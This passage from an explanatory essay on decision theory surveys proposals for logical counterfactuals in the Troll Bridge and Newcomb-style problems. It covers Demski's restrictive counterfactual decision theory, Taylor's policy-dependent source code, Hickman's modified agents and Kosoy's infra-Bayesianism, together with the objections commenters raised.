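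The logical traders are right about what the agent gets, whichever action it takes. But suppose that the physical traders have most of the money and that the agent is equally likely to choose either action. The market then prices the payoffs as follows:

| | Before the choice | After the agent takes one box | After the agent takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one box would pay | $5 | $10 | $0 |
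| What both boxes would pay | $6 | $11 | $1 |

A logical trader buys a claim on the payoff from one box at $5 and sells a claim on the payoff from both at $6. If the agent takes one box, the logical trader gains $5 on the first claim. But the physical traders know that the second box was full, so they conclude that taking both would have paid $11, and the logical trader loses $5 on the second claim. If the agent takes both boxes, the logical trader loses $5 on the first claim and gains $5 on the second. The logical traders can be right every time without making a profit, so their view may never dominate the market.

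Conditional contracts would avoid this problem. The bet on the action not taken would be void, and the logical trader would keep the $5.

Eisenstat once defended the agent's stubbornness. The agent takes one box only as an experiment, Eisenstat argued, so it may suspect that the predictor fills the box only for experiments, and no experiment could rule that out. Demski agreed that learning is impossible in such a world but didn't think this justified a rule that prevents learning in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Another commenter doubted that the price of a claim on an untaken action has to follow the physical traders. Demski said he had tried and failed to show that the logical traders win, and that he would welcome a proof.

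### Agreement in practice

According to the Dutch book argument, an agent's counterfactuals must equal its conditional expectations, but an agent that computes its counterfactuals from conditional expectations refuses to cross the bridge. Demski proposes that counterfactuals and conditional expectations should agree in every situation the agent actually encounters, but may differ in hypothetical ones. He calls a theory with this property restrictive counterfactual decision theory.

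The agreement would come from learning. If the two estimates for an action keep differing, the agent can gain valuable information by trying it. An agent that cares enough about the future and doesn't fear doing permanent damage will therefore keep trying the action, and the results will bring the estimates together. If the agent does fear permanent damage, the estimates may differ forever, although Demski would be suspicious of an agent that claimed to have good grounds for the difference.

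By either method, an agent that has crossed the bridge safely many times should expect to cross safely again. Demski's rule is that counterfactuals must fit what happens when the agent takes the action, but not necessarily everything the agent can prove about the action beforehand.

It isn't obvious how to make this work in a market. An ordinary conditional contract combines a bet that the agent crosses safely with a hedge that pays if the agent doesn't cross. If PA proved L, the first bet would be worthless, and the conditional probability of a safe crossing would fall to zero. Demski suggests a contract that can't be split into parts. It would pay out if the agent crossed safely, pay nothing if the bridge exploded, and return the buyer's money if the agent didn't cross.

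Suppose a trader sees a proof of L and sells this contract to profit from it. The trader makes money only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. If the agent stays off, the trade is void, and if the agent crosses safely, the trader loses money. The proof alone earns the trader nothing, so the contract can keep its price even while L trades at $1. In Appel's capped market, the price of L itself might be slow to respond to the proof. In Demski's market, beliefs would follow proofs, and the connection to proofs would be looser only where the agent chooses an action.

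This agent would probably still need a chicken rule, because it learns nothing from void contracts about an action it never takes. Adding the rule doesn't bring back the Löbian proof. If the agent crosses despite a proof of L, it may have crossed because of the chicken rule, but it may also have crossed for a good reason, namely that the contract was valuable.

Demski's proposal requires giving up the usual ratio formula for conditional probability. Some philosophers, including Alan Hájek, already treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by a ratio, partly so that it makes sense when the condition has probability zero. But as far as Demski knew, they still accept the formula whenever that probability is above zero. He would have to reject it in some of those cases. He admitted that his sketch of the contract sounded like "a huge hack".

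The agent may still refuse to cross if the wrong traders start with most of the money. Demski therefore aimed only to define rationality in a way that permits crossing, without showing that an agent who stays off is irrational. He also left aside problems in which an agent does better by ignoring what it has observed, since he expected those to need a separate solution.

### Trolls aimed at counterfactuals

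A new troll could blow up the bridge if the agent crosses while its counterfactual and conditional expectations disagree. This brings back the Löbian proof. If PA proves L, the conditional expectation is −10, so if the agent crosses because its counterfactual expectation is higher, the two disagree and the bridge explodes. Demski accepts the result but doesn't consider it a paradox. He argues that this troll punishes any agent that decides differently from EDT, and EDT doesn't cross, so obviously no agent should. He had rejected, on similar grounds, a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses despite a proof against crossing, because it begs the question of how to evaluate actions.

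The commenter who had proposed that troll then tried to use Demski's own standard, that counterfactuals should match reality, against him. Suppose that PA proves L and the agent crosses. The commenter argued that either the chicken rule fired or the agent's counterfactual didn't match reality. Both are bad reasons to cross, so the bridge explodes. This argument is meant to show within PA that L follows from its own provability, and Löb's theorem then implies that PA proves L.

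Demski pointed out a gap in this argument. To show that the counterfactual was wrong, the commenter had to show that crossing really yields −10, but had assumed only that PA proves it does. The commenter conceded the mistake but still found the agent alarming, because it would believe that it was about to cross and that crossing entailed −10, yet estimate that crossing would go well. The commenter questioned whether anyone could trust such an agent's other counterfactuals.

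Demski replied that this was the sacrifice he was making, and that some such sacrifice was unavoidable because an agent whose estimates always follow its proofs fails the Troll Bridge problem. He would call such a counterfactual wrong in logic but not in reality, since the agent might have crossed many similar bridges safely. And if the theory works, the agent never sees the proof. The commenter's own suggestions, that the agent stop thinking about the bridge or restore its earlier beliefs, involve the same sacrifice, because they also try to produce an estimate that doesn't follow from what the agent could prove.

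Another commenter posed a harder challenge. Suppose the agent's counterfactuals come from some system of reasoning X, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. We can then repeat the first Troll Bridge proof with X in place of PA. If X proves that crossing yields −10 and the agent crosses anyway, X must also have proved that crossing yields something else. X is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem for X, X proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent doesn't cross.

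The argument needs X to resemble PA in several ways, including being able to reason about its own proofs. Demski said that his X would be much too weak for this, since he wanted very few rules for counterfactuals. The commenter had anticipated this reply and asked why, if leaving out some rule of inference makes X safe, we shouldn't leave it out of the agent's logic and do without a second system. It also seems reasonable to want counterfactuals to be closed under inference, so that someone who works out what would happen if they crossed can work out what would follow from that.

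Demski agreed that this was a serious concern. Even an inductor that started without any logic might come to trust something like PA, and would then be vulnerable. But he thought the bad inference was the step from "the agent won't both cross and be safe" to "if the agent crossed, it wouldn't be safe". The first statement is true of any agent that stays off the bridge, for whatever reason, so it shouldn't determine the second.

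The commenter still objected that an agent that starts out believing that crossing yields 10 crosses only because somebody gave it the right answer. Another agent could start out believing that crossing yields −10, never cross, and so never discover its mistake. The commenter added that a version of CDT is only as good as its method for producing counterfactuals, and that Demski had listed properties he wanted without giving a method. This criticism seems right about the theory as it stood in 2021. Demski could show that crossing is compatible with respecting proofs, but he needed a learning result to show that an agent would come to cross on its own.

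### Changing the agent's code

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), Jessica Taylor argues against looking for counterfactuals of this kind. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A, takes action X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. Since A outputs X, a world in which A outputs Y is contradictory, and we soon run into the contradiction when we reason about it.

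Her first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can use ordinary if-then statements about each action. Proof-based decision theory works this way. Afterwards, anyone who has calculated the robot's choice finds that every if-then statement about the other action is trivially true. This makes it hard for one agent to judge another's decision. Taylor agreed with Demski that Troll Bridge is a problem for this approach, because the approach probably needs a chicken rule.

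Her second alternative, which she prefers, is policy-dependent source code. A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible series of observations. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy, and therefore different code, say B. It would also have seen B as its code, so the imagined world contains no contradiction. This approach requires giving up the idea that what an agent sees depends only on its earlier actions, because the code it sees depends on its whole policy.

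This approach doesn't need a chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs. A proof that A outputs X doesn't make statements about Y trivially true, because an agent that took Y wouldn't be running A. But Taylor thought the approach could still fail at the bridge, depending on how we choose the other code. For instance, we could add a special case that makes the agent cross. She called many such choices stupid, and a troll could punish them.

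Demski objected that the most plausible world in which an agent has different code might be nothing like the real one. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and left has always yielded 10. To evaluate right, the agent has to imagine a version of itself that goes right despite this experience. Perhaps such agents mostly exist in worlds where right yields 100.

He developed this into a case where the agent never learns. The case uses a series of possible agents, where agent N goes right if it has done so at most 1/N of the time. If a tenth of these agents are in very rewarding worlds, then by around N = 10 one of them will look much better off than the real agent. Whenever the real agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, it can pretend to be that agent by going right. So it keeps going right about one time in ten, even though left is always better.

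Taylor answered that the alternative is at least as strange, since it requires imagining that a program for finding the best action outputs an obviously worse one. If an agent goes right, it is more natural to infer that it isn't a pure optimiser. She noticed that this resembles the smoking lesion problem and expected her theory to have a lot in common with EDT. That similarity suggests the theory may fail on Troll Bridge. If the agent infers that a program that crosses most plausibly does so for a bad reason, it will still not cross, for the same reason as before.

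Another commenter proposed changing the code as little as possible, so that it differs from A only in returning Y in this one situation. Joshua Hickman uses the same idea in *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*. His example is a professor considering slashing his own car's tires. The professor knows that he is sensible, so he could infer that if he slashed them, he must have had an excellent reason. But that doesn't tell him what would happen if he slashed them right now.

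Hickman defines an operation that takes an agent, a situation and a choice, and builds a new agent that makes that choice in that situation and otherwise behaves as before. In the 5-and-10 problem, the original agent looks for proofs about what these modified agents would get. One always takes the 5 and gets 5, and the other always takes the 10 and gets 10. The spurious proof relied on "the agent takes the 10" being false. That statement is true of the second modified agent by construction, so the proof fails whatever order the original agent searches in.

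A reader pointed out that this is basically CDT and might fail on other problems that proof-based agents were designed to solve. Hickman acknowledged a drawback in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the other player cooperates only if its own cooperation is what makes the agent cooperate. A modified agent that cooperates regardless doesn't meet this condition, so the original agent finds that the other player always defects, and it defects too.

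Hickman doesn't discuss Troll Bridge, but we can apply his modified agent to it. If the troll blows up the bridge when PA is inconsistent, the agent gets 10 for crossing if PA is consistent and −10 otherwise. PA can prove neither result, so an agent that acts only on proofs has no estimate for crossing and falls back on its default, though it is no longer certain of an explosion. An agent that used probabilities and gave PA a 1% chance of being inconsistent would value crossing at 9.8 and would cross.

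The approach does worse against a troll that examines the agent's reasons, a weakness that Taylor described. The modified agent crosses because its code contains an inserted instruction to do so. If the troll punishes crossing for that reason, the original agent estimates −10 for crossing and stays off the bridge, even if the troll would have let it cross had it done so because of a better estimate.

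### Learning without logic, and the missing mathematics

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism, questioned whether a solution had to respect logic in Demski's sense. An ordinary Bayesian agent usually needs one of its hypotheses to describe the world completely. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe the world partially, as a set of constraints. If the world satisfies them, the agent should eventually do at least as well as the hypothesis implies it can.

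Demski couldn't see how to construct an interesting version of Troll Bridge for an infra-Bayesian agent. He found it plausible that such an agent would handle the bridge well, because it would eventually discard any hypothesis that led it to do badly. But a capable learner presumably does some logical reasoning internally, even if its learning algorithm has no explicit logic in it, and Demski wanted to know how that reasoning avoids the Löbian proof.

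Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but didn't know what would result. She also thought that learning clearly required that no action do permanent harm. Demski expected his own theory to need the same condition, because his agent explores only when it judges exploration worthwhile.

Readers later asked whether anyone had attempted the mathematics that Demski had described as ready to start. One commenter outlined a theory of logical counterfactuals. They expected an agent using it to cross the bridge, cooperate with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, and avoid the Dutch book by keeping its counterfactuals in line with its conditional expectations. They hadn't fully formalised the theory or explained how an agent would learn its counterfactuals, and that explanation is what Demski's proposal most needs.
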